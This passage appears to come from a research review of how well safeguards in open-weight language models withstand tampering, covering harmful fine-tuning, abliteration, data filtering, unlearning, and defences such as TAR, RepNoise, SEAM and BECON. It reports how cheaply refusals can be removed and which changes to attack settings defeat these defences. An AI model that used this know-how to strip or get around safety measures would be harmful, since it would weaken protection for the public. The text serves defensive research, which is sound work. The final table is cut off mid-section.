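The earlier the interventions began, the more cleanly a linear probe could separate safe text from harmful text using the models' internal activity, especially with tags. But starting at 0%, which gave the cleanest separation, didn't produce the safest model under ordinary sampling. A model can apparently get better at distinguishing harmful text without retaining its refusals any better.

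The study's main limitation is that its fine-tuning was a single pass through ordinary mathematics problems. This tests how well the models' alignment survives fine-tuning that isn't meant to remove it. An attacker would choose data that teaches the model to comply with harmful requests, train for longer, and try again if the first attempt failed. *Safety Pretraining* has the same limitation.

### Harmful fine-tuning

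In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) attacked two of Maini and colleagues' instruction-tuned models by fine-tuning them on harmful examples. One was an ordinary model, and the other had been trained on text filtered to remove toxic and harmful material. The researchers used full fine-tuning and LoRA, with 3,900 examples and 1,218 training steps, and also tested versions of each model with extra defences.

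The filtered models were only slightly more resistant on average, and not consistently. They were also considerably easier to trick with prompts containing many examples of compliance. If each training example averaged 200 tokens, the attack processed about 4 million tokens, only about 0.0007% as many as in the pretraining data.

This is a weaker test of early alignment than it appears. O'Brien and colleagues describe the model as filtered, and don't mention rewritten text, refusals or moral education. Filtering alone had already failed Maini and colleagues' test. The attack also had a fixed size, so we can't tell whether reversing one model's alignment would have taken 100 steps and the other's 1,000.

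The full recipe did better in a small study, *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025), which tested models on 50 harmful prompts after an edit that removes a refusal direction. The model trained with the full recipe kept most of its refusals, while the one trained with only safe and rewritten text lost many of them. But the edit involves no training, so the result may not carry over to fine-tuning. Gemma 2, for example, resisted several attacks but gave way to another.

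The most encouraging result comes from Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*. They split pretraining text into short segments (up to 100 words, for example), and a small classifier added a label after each one, either "safe" or "unsafe" with the kind of harm. An end-of-text marker followed each "unsafe" label, so the model learned to stop there. They used the same format in fine-tuning so that the model would check its own answers as it wrote them.

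Li and colleagues first tried this in an artificial world of drugs and their effects, using models with 135 million parameters. The models were supposed to explain what a drug does but refuse to name one that causes a given harm. Filtering the training data removed sentences of the form "heart failure can be caused by drug B" but left "drug B leads to heart failure". After harmless fine-tuning, the model trained on the filtered data still answered 43% of the harmful requests, because it had learned to reverse the harmless statements. A model trained on data in which the harmful sentences were rewritten answered 62%.

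Removing every mention of a harmful effect brought the share of harmful requests the model answered close to zero, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73% to 54%. With the verdicts, the model answered 2% of the harmful requests and got 75% of the safe questions right.

They then pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of real text. The model with verdicts complied less often than an ordinary one after both harmless and harmful fine-tuning. This is direct evidence that changing pretraining can help against an attacker, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining, because the verdicts were also in the fine-tuning data. Li and colleagues also assume that the attacker can only use the developer's fine-tuning service. Someone who has the weights can keep the model running after it produces an unsafe verdict.

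Tice and colleagues added synthetic text about well-behaved AI to some models' pretraining data. They tested a different kind of alignment by asking the models to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios. To see whether the effect would last, they fine-tuned the finished models on 728 million tokens of Python code and multiple-choice questions. This run was far longer than the one in the mathematics test and used about 1 token for every 750 in the original training. The models kept roughly the same level of alignment.

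However, this behaviour didn't change much after fine-tuning in the models without the added text either, so the test can't show that early alignment protected it.

Harmful data had a much larger effect. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned four models with LoRA on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice. All four became broadly misaligned, and the model previously trained on text about well-behaved AI was not consistently better aligned than the others.

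### Alignment data late in pretraining

Tice and colleagues also varied when the models saw the added text. Midtraining is a stage near the end of pretraining that uses higher-quality data, and here it was the last 50 billion tokens of 550 billion. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action:

| When the model saw the added text | Amount of added text | Base model | After fine-tuning |
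|---|---|---|---|
| Never | None | 45% | 35% |
| Throughout | 5.5 billion tokens | 9% | 13% |
| During midtraining only | 500 million tokens | 6% | 24% |
| In a short extra stage at the end | 500 million tokens | 1% | 15% |

Adding the text only in a short stage at the end worked almost as well as adding it throughout, and took less than a tenth as much text. This means developers can improve an existing base model without starting again. It also suggests that most of the benefit doesn't depend on starting early.

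One result hints that earlier alignment is harder to reverse. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the misalignment rate by 4 percentage points in the model trained on the text throughout, compared with 18 and 14 points in the two models given it only late in training. But the first model was also trained on eleven times as much of the text, so the amount could explain the difference just as well as the timing.

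Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, measured how much additional training data it takes to override alignment from this stage. They invented a job in which a model assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter of fairness rules or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model of about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents describing dispatchers who follow the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the crew chosen under the charter was also the cheapest.

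When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Baines and colleagues then repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples, or 2%, changed to favour the cheapest crew over the charter, and the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. They give the size of the conflicting data as 45,000 tokens in one place and 80,000 in another, so the midtraining data was between 2,400 and 4,200 times larger. The effect also appeared in smaller models and with up to a billion tokens of midtraining.

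When asked about the charter, the altered model still discussed and endorsed it about as often as before. A developer who tested the model only by conversation would have missed the change.

The result is less surprising than the ratio suggests, because the other 8,028 examples were consistent with both motives and only the 164 favoured one over the other. The model also had no earlier fine-tuning to follow the charter, whereas a released chat model has been trained extensively to refuse. Choosing crews in an invented world is also very different from refusing to help with a weapon. However, an attacker's dataset would consist entirely of conflicting examples, compared with 2% here.

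Other research on midtraining has had mixed results. According to Baines and colleagues, a team at Anthropic found that the effects of training on documents about a model's principles could last through reinforcement learning, while a team at OpenAI found that midtraining effects tended to disappear when models were trained to reason.

Late training can also make alignment more persistent. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, replaced 5% of the data in an OpenAI model's reinforcement learning with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty and caution. On 44 of 53 other tests of alignment and related behaviour, this model did better than one trained with the same compute but without those conversations. It also lost less of its alignment when they trained both models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical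 answers. They don't yet know why, but starting alignment training early can't be the reason. What the alignment data teaches, and how broadly it applies, may matter more than when it is used in training.

### An experiment that would settle it

None of these studies varies only the timing of a fixed amount of alignment data and then measures how much harmful fine-tuning it takes to remove the alignment. That experiment would need four versions of the same model, all trained on the same text, with the alignment data appearing only in the first tenth of pretraining, evenly throughout, only in the last tenth, or only after pretraining. The early-only version matters because a model that sees the data throughout also sees it at the end, so its resistance to harmful fine-tuning wouldn't show that starting early had helped.

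All four models would need to refuse about equally often before the attack. Otherwise, the researchers might mistake a safer starting point for greater resistance. They would then attack each model with several methods and many settings, as in TamperBench, and discard any attack that damaged the model's abilities. They would increase the number of training tokens until an attack succeeded, and compare the smallest number that worked on each model. The models would have to generate answers without methods like SafeBeam, since an attacker can switch those off. Each version would need at least three pretraining runs to show how much of the difference was due to chance.

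This experiment is affordable. Tice and colleagues needed about 20,000 GPU-hours for each 6.9-billion-parameter model, which they priced at $35,000. Twelve such models would cost $420,000 at their rate of $1.75 an hour, or about $810,000 at the recent median of $3.39. Running six attack methods with 40 trials each on all twelve models would take 2,880 runs and add less than $30,000, even if every run used 100 million tokens.

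If the model aligned earliest were clearly the hardest to reverse, that would confirm the LessWrong author's guess about timing, but the model's alignment could still be weak. Suppose removing the alignment took 1 million tokens when it came last in training and 100 million when it came first. The reversal cost ratio would rise a hundredfold, to about 2 in 10,000, and a successful run would cost the attacker about ten dollars in GPU time.

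## Is missing knowledge more expensive to restore than refusal is to remove?

Restoring missing knowledge appears to take far more compute than removing refusal. Volkov removed the refusals from an 8-billion-parameter model in five minutes on one GPU. In a test on a slightly smaller model, an attack that used 34 GPU-hours largely failed to restore the biology knowledge that the developers had filtered out of the pretraining data. But 34 GPU-hours is only about 0.2% of the compute used to train the model, and an attacker who has the missing text may not need to train the model at all.

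### Dispositions and knowledge

Refusal is a disposition, and one small change can reverse it for thousands of different requests. No similar change can restore missing knowledge, because a model that has never read about a subject lacks thousands of separate facts, and learning one doesn't supply the rest. Someone has to find text that contains the missing facts and train the model on it.

O'Brien and colleagues proposed this distinction to explain two results that seemed to conflict. Maini and colleagues had filtered harmful text out of the pretraining data, but this didn't make their models reliably harder to attack. O'Brien and colleagues filtered out a scientific subject, and this worked well. They suggest that a model can become toxic or attempt harmful requests without having read harmful text, because neither requires precise information. Scientific facts are precise and come from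 a small share of the training documents, so removing those documents also removes the facts.

A wider review by some of the same researchers supports the distinction but narrows it. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude that filtering gives lasting protection when it covers a whole field of science or engineering, but not when it targets a simple tendency or a niche scientific topic. Niche topics may be harder because a model can work out the missing facts from related ones, much as Li and colleagues' models reversed harmless statements about drugs. Hacking is difficult to filter because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Filtering also failed when Wallace and colleagues tried it on gpt-oss. Developers publish too little about their filters for anyone to say exactly why results differ.

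A filtered model isn't aligned in the usual sense, since it may try to help with a harmful request but do it badly. The reversal cost ratio still applies, though, because the immunization framework also covers attacks that teach a model something new. The numerator is then the cost of restoring the knowledge.

### Filtering a subject out of pretraining

O'Brien and colleagues pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. The last 50 billion tokens were higher-quality text with a lot of science in it. They filtered out text on dual-use biology, which has both beneficial and harmful applications, in up to two stages:

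1. A program searched every document for 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had extracted from relevant papers. Documents with fewer than two of these terms went straight into the training data.
2. A small classifier read the remaining documents and decided which to remove.

The strong filter skipped the second stage and removed every document with two or more of the terms, or 8.4% of the documents in the main part of pretraining and 9.4% in the last part. A weaker version used the classifier in the last part and removed only 5% of the documents there. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation, even when the classifier ran on all the data. In one test, the word search caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant.

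They measured what the models knew with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of biology that is harmless in itself but related to dangerous work. A model can score 46% on it by always choosing the longest answer, compared with 25% by guessing at random. They therefore set aside 405 of the 1,273 questions, which three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model judges each option without seeing the others.

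| | No filter | Strong filter | Weaker filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| Without the guessable questions | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |
| Options judged separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General ability, average of four tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

When the models judged each option separately, filtering lowered their scores to about chance. On the ordinary multiple-choice questions, the filtered models kept about half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing, even with the guessable questions excluded. Filtering hardly changed the models' general ability.

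O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens, on scientific papers about the missing subject. Two runs used full fine-tuning and two used LoRA. The filtered models resisted throughout and withstood over ten times as much training as models with the best defences that developers can add after pretraining. One such defence, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its internal activity when it encounters harmful material.

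Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' scores. This is an advantage over refusal training, because benign fine-tuning can't restore knowledge that the new text doesn't contain.

The researchers also tried adding deliberately false biology to the training data, hoping a misinformed model would be harder to correct than an ignorant one. This didn't clearly improve on filtering, and on some tests the models scored higher than before. The researchers suspect the false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

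These models were not very capable; the unfiltered one scored 53% on the full biology test, compared with 72% for Llama 3.1 8B. A stronger model might learn the missing material from fewer examples, so the 10,000-step result may not hold for the models people worry about most.

### Supplying the information in the prompt

Filtering stops a model from learning a subject during pretraining, but the model can still use information about that subject in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. An attacker with the right document can therefore bypass filtering without training the model.

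The test made this easy, because every prompt contained a passage with the answer. In practice, an attacker would first have to know which documents to look for, and would need many of them for a long project. The researchers also point out that anyone who can search for the information could read it without a model's help. That is reassuring if the attacker only wants to look something up, but less so if they need help understanding a difficult paper.

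Adding circuit breaking to filtered models initially solved this problem, because they gave poor answers even when the prompt included the abstract. But when the researchers fine-tuned the models and also supplied the abstracts, every defence they had tested failed. Fine-tuning may not need to teach the model much biology in this combined attack, because the facts are already in the prompt. If undoing the circuit breaking is enough, the attack could require little more fine-tuning than removing refusals does.

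### The reversal cost ratio for a filtered model

Each of the 6.9-billion-parameter models took about 15,632 GPU-hours to train on H100s. An attack took about 17 hours on two H200s, which have more memory than H100s but compute at about the same speed. The two ways of calculating the ratio give:

by GPU time: 34 / 15,632 ≈ 0.2%

by tokens: 305 million / 550 billion ≈ 0.06%

The figures differ because each GPU processed about a quarter as many tokens per hour during the attack as during pretraining. Large training runs usually use hardware more efficiently than small ones.

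By GPU time, this is more than 18,000 times the ratio for removing Llama 3 70B's refusals, which was 12 in 100 million. Part of the difference comes from the unusually short pretraining. If the same 305-million-token attack had been run on a model pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, the ratio by tokens would have been about 2 in 100,000.

Since the attack didn't succeed, these figures are lower bounds on what it would take to restore the knowledge. Most of the range remains untested, because this attack stopped at about one five-hundredth of the strong threshold, measured in GPU time. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps isn't a large amount of training, and that anyone who can manage 100 steps can almost certainly manage more.

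Extending the attack to 55 billion tokens, a tenth of the number used in pretraining, would cost about $5,300 in GPU time at the recent median rental price and the efficiency of the original pretraining. But the attacker would have to train the model on the same papers about 360 times. A model learns less and less from each repetition, so it would need new text to keep learning.

### Is data the real barrier?

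O'Brien and colleagues think that good data may be a bigger obstacle for attackers than compute. They cite the WMDP datasets and tests, which cost more than $200,000 to build. The compute contract for all of their pretraining runs was $476,000, so WMDP cost at least 42% as much. If attackers had to spend a similar amount on data, the reversal cost ratio would be much closer to one than if we counted only GPU time.

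This comparison probably exaggerates the barrier. The $200,000 also paid for the test questions and for material on subjects other than biology. The researchers guess that an attacker's data might cost tens of thousands of dollars. But WMDP is deliberately harmless, and dangerous material might be much harder to obtain or to recognize as correct. Nobody knows how well the effort put into such a dataset predicts the damage it can do.

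Even if the full $200,000 were right, it would matter much less for larger models:

| Model or project | Pretraining compute | $200,000 of data as a share |
|---|---|---|
| One 6.9-billion-parameter model, at the median H100 price | $53,000 | 380% |
| All of O'Brien and colleagues' pretraining | $476,000 | 42% |
| Llama 3 70B, at the median H100 price | $21.7 million | 0.9% |
| A hypothetical frontier model | $1 billion | 0.02% |

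The share shrinks because a bigger model costs more to train, while the amount of text on a subject stays the same. Bigger models also tend to learn more from each example, so an attacker may need less of that text. By contrast, the ratio in the first row is far above one, but only because the model is so cheap to train, so the high ratio doesn't make its safeguards strong in any useful sense.

Data is also as easy to share as a LoRA adapter and more reusable, since the same text works with every model. The absolute expense still matters, though, because someone with a few hundred dollars and no scientific training can remove refusals but probably couldn't put together a reliable dataset on advanced biology. Filtering may be most useful against people like this, who also have the most to gain from a knowledgeable model.

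### A filtered model that relearned quickly

A more recent study seems to contradict the 10,000-step result. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) attacked many existing defences, including the strongly filtered model. In one setting, that model passed 60% on WMDP-Bio after only about 126 steps, higher than the unfiltered model had scored before any attack. In a setting with smaller weight adjustments, it reached only 48% after 510 steps.

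The two groups used different training data and different tests:

| | O'Brien and colleagues | Rosati and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Scientific papers | 1,020 questions from the benchmark, with answers |
| Longest attack | 10,000 steps | 510 steps |
| Test questions | Guessable questions removed, or options judged separately | 255 other questions from the full benchmark |
| Score before the attack | 35% or 24% | 41% |

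After 126 steps, the model had seen about 760 questions, less than one pass through the training set. It could have learned some biology from them, especially if several questions covered the same topic. But it could also have learned quirks of the benchmark, such as the correct answer often being the longest.

A rough calculation shows how much the quirks could explain. About 32% of the questions in the full benchmark are guessable. If the model had learned to answer all of these and had stayed at 34.7% on the others, its overall score would have been

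0.32 × 100% + 0.68 × 34.7% ≈ 55%

The model reached 62%, so this can't be the whole explanation. The rest could come from real knowledge or from weaker clues in the remaining questions, since O'Brien and colleagues removed only questions that all three of their test models had guessed correctly.

They had already checked whether filtered models just lacked practice with multiple-choice tests. After training on about 99,000 documents of general exam questions, the filtered and unfiltered models both improved by only about two percentage points on the harder biology questions, so unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain the filtered models' low scores. But general exams may not share WMDP-Bio's quirks, so the check can't show what the model learned from the benchmark's own questions.

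Filtering also held up better than the other defences in the same experiment. In the setting where the filtered model took 126 steps, an ordinary Llama 3.1 8B took 10, and nine versions of Llama with other defences took between 20 and 66. The filtered model starts out less capable than Llama, so filtering may not explain all of its slowness. A fairer comparison would be with an otherwise identical unfiltered model, which the main results don't include.

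These results show that the 10,000-step figure applies to one kind of training data and one way of scoring, but not that 760 questions can teach a model a field of biology. Because the reversal cost ratio depends on the successful attack that requires the fewest resources, the filtered models also need to be fine-tuned on question-and-answer data and scored on open-ended tasks, which give them no answer options to guess from.

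### Unlearning hides knowledge

Unlearning is further training meant to remove specific knowledge from a trained model. It appeals to developers because it costs far less than repeating pretraining on filtered data. One common method, RMU, trains the model to produce meaningless internal activity on text about the unwanted subject, while keeping its activity on other subjects the same.

The knowledge usually comes back quickly. In Rosati and colleagues' comparison of nine defences, the model treated with RMU passed 60% after about 23 steps. Other unlearning methods did little better.

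*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote et al., 2025) showed that a model can quickly relearn what it was trained to forget, even if the unlearning appears to have worked perfectly. The researchers pretrained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's predictions on both languages until the two behaved almost identically. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model relearned it much faster than the English-only model learned it.

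A third model started from random weights and also learned to copy the English-only model. It learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. All three models behaved alike before the attack, so the difference in learning speed came from what remained in their weights. Bakman and colleagues proved that models with identical behaviour can respond very differently to training, and here that happened without anyone building a fragile model on purpose.

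### Distillation after unlearning

This finding suggests a way to make unlearning last. Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. If the teacher has unlearned a subject and the student starts from random weights, the student learns the teacher's remaining behavior without the knowledge still hidden in the teacher's weights.

Lee and colleagues tried this with three unlearning methods on models of 100 to 300 million parameters. Besides removing Korean, they removed multiplication and division from models that could also add and subtract. They attacked each model for 500 steps at ten different learning rates and recorded the attacker's best result at each point. The distilled students relearned much more slowly than the unlearned teachers, and in some cases about as slowly as models pretrained on filtered data. Students did worse when unlearning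 had damaged the teacher or left some of the skill behind.

Training a student from scratch costs the developer about as much as pretraining, so they also tested a cheaper version called UNDO. It starts the student partway between the teacher's weights and random ones:

student's starting weights = (1 − α) × teacher's weights + αβ × random noise

Here β sets the amount of noise and α sets how far the student starts from the teacher. With α at zero, the student is an exact copy, and with both α and β at one, it starts from scratch. A higher α damages more of the hidden knowledge, but the student then needs more training to recover its other abilities. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of filtering with 60–80% of the compute and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

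Results on a real model were weaker. UNDO made Gemma 2 2B slower to relearn the biology and hacking knowledge in WMDP, but lowered its MMLU score by about 5%. Some other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues blame the short distillation, which used only 0.015% as much data as the original pretraining.

The attacks were also short. In the Korean experiment, 500 steps amounted to about 8 million tokens, or 0.4% of the 2 billion used to pretrain the bilingual model. The developer may therefore have to spend most of what a new model costs on a defence that nobody has tested against attacks costing more than a small fraction of that amount. The expense is easier to justify for companies that already distil large models into smaller, cheaper ones, since they would only have to add the unlearning step.

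### Knowledge localization

Filtering depends on labelling text correctly, which is hard for trillions of tokens. Dangerous facts can appear in documents that look harmless, and a strict filter also removes useful text. Knowledge localization avoids some of these errors by letting the model learn the unwanted subject in a part of the network that the developer can delete.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, did this with a model of 254 million parameters trained on 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia. They reserved a small part of each layer for biology and handled the text in three ways:

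- Articles labelled as biology could change only the reserved weights.
- For a tenth of the other articles, the program switched the reserved weights off, so that the rest of the model learned to work without them.
- The remaining articles could change every weight.

After training, they set the reserved weights to zero. The method can still work even though the labels missed some biology in the last group of articles. Once the reserved weights begin to specialize in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject mostly changes those weights too.

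They measured this effect in a smaller model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the unwanted knowledge. When they left a fifth of the Spanish unlabelled, the rest of the model learned only as much from those 144 million tokens as it would have from about 1 million in ordinary training. Less knowledge leaked in larger models, although the largest in this test had only 64 million parameters.

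To compare the cost of relearning, Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned several versions of the Wikipedia model until they predicted biology text as well as a model that had never lost the subject. Half of the fine-tuning text was biology and half was not, and the last column counts both:

| Defence | Biology tokens needed to relearn | All tokens processed, as a share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning with RMU | 13 million | 0.7% |
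| Filtering out biology | 85 million | 4.6% |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 92 million | 4.9% |
| Knowledge localization | 92 million | 4.9% |

Relearning took about seven times as much fine-tuning after localization as after unlearning, and about as much as after strict filtering. Localization also preserved more of the model's knowledge of medicine and chemistry than strict filtering did, but training took 5–6% more compute to reach the same general ability. A developer can also offer trusted users, such as medical researchers, a copy of the model with the reserved weights intact.

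The experiments measured how well the models predicted text, which is only a rough guide to what they could help someone do. Shilov and colleagues also expect that their models, like filtered models, can use information in the prompt.

### How high could the ratio go?

These are the highest reversal cost ratios of any successful attack described so far, but they come from a tiny model and a broad subject. Biology made up 3.7% of the Wikipedia text, or about 137 million tokens. The filtered models caught up with the original model after training on 85 to 92 million tokens of biology text, somewhat less than the original was trained on.

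This suggests an upper limit on the compute needed to restore missing knowledge. An attacker who has the text that a developer removed can train the model on it, using roughly that text's share of the pretraining compute. The strong filter in O'Brien and colleagues' experiments removed about 8.5% of the documents, or some 47 billion tokens if they were of average length, so restoring everything it removed might take up to a tenth of the pretraining compute. Their attack used less than 1% as many tokens as the filter removed, so it's not surprising that the models resisted it, although the papers used in the attack were probably much more relevant than most of the removed text.

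Some evidence suggests that models learn less from text they see after pretraining, which could make the ceiling somewhat higher. But an attacker would probably need less than the whole subject, because more than half of what the word search flagged in testing was irrelevant, and a particular harmful project would draw on only part of the rest. A developer could push the ratio close to one only by filtering out most of what the model could learn, which would leave it of little use to anyone.

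Even if restoring missing knowledge took only a few percent of the pretraining compute, the cost could still keep many attackers out. For Llama 3 70B, 5% of the pretraining compute would cost about $1.1 million at the recent median price, compared with less than $2.50 for removing its refusals. A company or a government could afford the $1.1 million, but few individuals could.

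## Can weights be made to resist fine-tuning?

Developers can make weights somewhat slower to fine-tune, but no method tested so far makes a model's refusals hard to remove. Most methods withstood some attacks but failed when researchers changed the training settings or edited the model without training it. Rosati and colleagues proved that an informed attacker can undo one broad class of these methods with effort that grows only in proportion to the model's size.

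The methods in this section try to make a model's weights hard to train towards harm. They mostly leave in the knowledge that filtering would keep out.

### Preparing a model for an attack

In 2023, Henderson and colleagues proposed self-destructing models, which should remain useless for a harmful task even after someone trains them for it. By their standard, a defence also succeeds if the attack wrecks the model, because the attacker ends up with nothing worth having. Three later designs pursue similar goals for language models:

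- Representation noising (RepNoise) trains a model until its internal activity on harmful text resembles random noise. Harmful fine-tuning then has less to build on, so it should take more steps.
- Tampering attack resistance (TAR) rehearses the attack. In each round, a program fine-tunes the model on harmful examples for a few steps, measures how harmful it has become, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would do less damage next time. A second term keeps the model's behaviour on harmless text close to what it was.
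- SEAM, the method behind "self-destructive language models", makes the attack backfire. It tries to make every step towards harmful answers a step away from general competence.

SEAM does this through gradients. Suppose g₁ is the gradient for harmful text and g₂ the gradient for harmless text. If an attacker takes a small step of size η to lower the harmful loss, then

change in harmless loss ≈ −η × (g₁ · g₂)

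When the two gradients point in similar directions, their product g₁ · g₂ is positive, and training on one kind of text usually helps with the other. SEAM pushes the gradients to point in opposite directions, which makes the product negative, so training on harmful text raises the loss on harmless text.

TAR's simulated attacks have to be short because training repeats them hundreds of times. In one replication, the developers ran 750 rounds of 4 to 16 attack steps each. A real attacker can train for far longer.

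### Changing the learning rate

Rosati and colleagues tested the models that the developers of RepNoise and TAR had released, and varied the learning rate. They counted the steps until a classifier judged more than 60% of the model's answers harmful:

| Model | Smallest learning rate | 5 times larger | 30 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no added defence | 293 steps | 96 steps | 40 steps |
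| TAR | 58% harmful after 2,597 steps | 103 steps | 46 steps |
| RepNoise | 10% harmful after 2,597 steps | 216 steps | 63 steps |

At the largest learning rate, RepNoise took only 23 more steps to break than an ordinary model, though testing only the smallest rate would have made it seem very hard to break. Even the 23-step difference may not come from the defence, because the released models may have been built on different versions of Llama.

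The same thing happened with knowledge that developers had tried to remove. At the smallest learning rate, the TAR model's score on the biology test WMDP-Bio rose only from 29% to 31% in 510 steps. At a rate five times larger, it passed 60% after about 126 steps. The finished Llama model eventually reached 60% with each of the nine defences that developers had added to it.

Qi and colleagues had already reported in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that such safeguards can fail when the attacker makes small changes to the fine-tuning setup. An attacker can try several learning rates with little extra effort, so a defence that works at only one of them barely raises the reversal cost ratio.

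### Attacks that don't train the model

Refusal training leaves most harmful abilities intact, so an attacker may not need to train anything. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, applied TAR and SEAM to Llama 3.1 8B and then tried abliteration, which edits refusals out of the weights. The table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded before and after the edit on three sets of requests:

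| Defence | BeaverTails | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% → 85% | 5% → 97% | 7% → 97% |
| SEAM | 2% → 73% | 0% → 96% | 1% → 93% |
| TAR | 5% → 26% | 4% → 62% | 29% → 33% |

SEAM barely helped, which makes sense because its defence acts through gradients and the edit doesn't use them. Starting the model's answer with a few compliant words, which also requires no training, had much less effect than the edit, adding at most nine percentage points on its own.

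These figures overstate how many requests a single edited model would answer, because Kuo and colleagues made 96 versions of the edit and counted a request as successful if any version answered it. But an attacker wouldn't need all 96, since ten versions chosen using separate requests achieved, on average, 85% of the success rate of all 96.

TAR's better results are hard to interpret. The paper gives its success rate on HarmBench as 33% in one place and 77% in another, apparently for the same search. In a separate experiment on BeaverTails, abliteration succeeded 83% of the time against TAR, compared with 26% in the table. TAR also lowered the model's MMLU score from 68.0% to 47.4%, while SEAM lowered it to 63.0%. Some of TAR's apparent safety may therefore come from a general loss of ability, which would fail the stability condition for immunization.

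Kuo and colleagues also tried training models to withstand abliteration. Combining this training with TAR cut the success rate of abliteration from 99% to 67% and that of fine-tuning from 77% to 43%, but abliteration still removed most of the refusals.

### Why steep curvature slows training

Another group of methods relies on the geometry of training. We can picture the loss as a landscape in which each position is a set of weights and the height is the loss. Training moves the weights downhill. Curvature measures how quickly the slope changes, so a narrow ravine has high curvature and a broad valley has low curvature.

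Take a single weight x with the loss ½Lx², where L is the curvature. The slope is Lx, and a training step with learning rate η gives

new x = x − ηLx = (1 − ηL)x

If η is 1/L, the step lands exactly on the minimum. If η is larger than 2/L, each step moves x further from the minimum. So when the curvature L is high, the attacker has to take small steps.

An attacker normally has to use the same learning rate η for every direction. Suppose the curvature is a million in one direction and 1 in another. The steep direction limits η to about one millionth. At that rate, each step covers a millionth of the remaining distance in the gentle direction, so halving that distance takes about 693,000 steps.

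Momentum helps, because it lets training build up speed in a consistent direction. The mathematician Yurii Nesterov found a form of momentum with the best possible guarantee for methods that use only gradients. For a smooth, bowl-shaped loss, it comes within ε of the minimum once the number of steps k satisfies

k ≥ √(2L × distance² / ε) − 1

Here L is the largest curvature, and "distance" is how far the starting weights are from the best ones. Making L a million times larger multiplies the number of steps in this guarantee by a thousand.

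The formula gives a number of steps that is always enough for a bowl-shaped loss. Some bowl-shaped losses require about that many, but an attacker may need fewer for a particular model. Language models also don't have bowl-shaped losses. The bound is a good reason to expect high curvature to slow training, but only experiments can show by how much.

Rosati and colleagues use it to classify ways of slowing an attack. A defender could trap training in a bad part of the loss landscape, but such traps are rare and hard to find, and training with added randomness can escape them. The defender could also move the starting weights further from the attacker's goal, but pretrained weights are already close to good solutions for most tasks. The remaining option is to change the landscape's curvature.

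### Slowing only harmful training

A defence that slows every kind of training fails the optional trainability condition, so some researchers have tried to change the landscape for harmful data alone. Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, use the condition number κ, which is the largest curvature divided by the smallest. With a suitable learning rate, the squared distance to the best weights after t steps is at most

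(1 − 1/κ)^t × the squared distance at the start

This limit falls to a tenth of its starting value in 22 steps when κ is 10, and in about 23,000 steps when κ is 10,000.

Zheng and colleagues define an immunized model as one that has a much higher κ for harmful training than the raw data would give, a κ for harmless training that is no higher, and about the same ability as before. They show that this isn't always possible. In the linear models they analysed, it depends on the directions in which the harmful and harmless data vary. If the two datasets vary most in the same directions, and least in the same directions, no model can slow one kind of training without slowing the other. That could be a serious obstacle in subjects like biology, where dangerous and beneficial work rely on much of the same knowledge.

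Zheng and colleagues also assume an unusually limited attacker, who trains one new layer on top of a model and keeps its other weights frozen. Anyone who has the weights can change all of them. The researchers reported that the method worked on two kinds of image model as well, but they didn't test it on language models.

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) point out in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* that a high κ isn't enough. The formula only sets an upper limit on the attacker's distance from the optimum after t steps, and the actual distance may be much smaller. If the harmful loss slopes steeply where training starts, it can still fall quickly. Their method, BECON, therefore raises the condition number and flattens the harmful loss around the released weights, so that the first steps of harmful training achieve little.

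Most of the protection comes from the flattening. When Llama 2 7B was fine-tuned on mathematics problems with 20% harmful examples mixed in, 23.9% of its answers to harmful requests were harmful with neither change. Raising the condition number alone reduced this to 20.1%, flattening alone to 10.4%, and both together to 3.7%.

When the attacker used only harmful data, BECON delayed the damage. The table shows the share of harmful answers after different numbers of passes through the data:

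| Defence | 5 passes | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | 43% | 51% | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| RepNoise | 13% | 16% | 16% | 43% | 56% |
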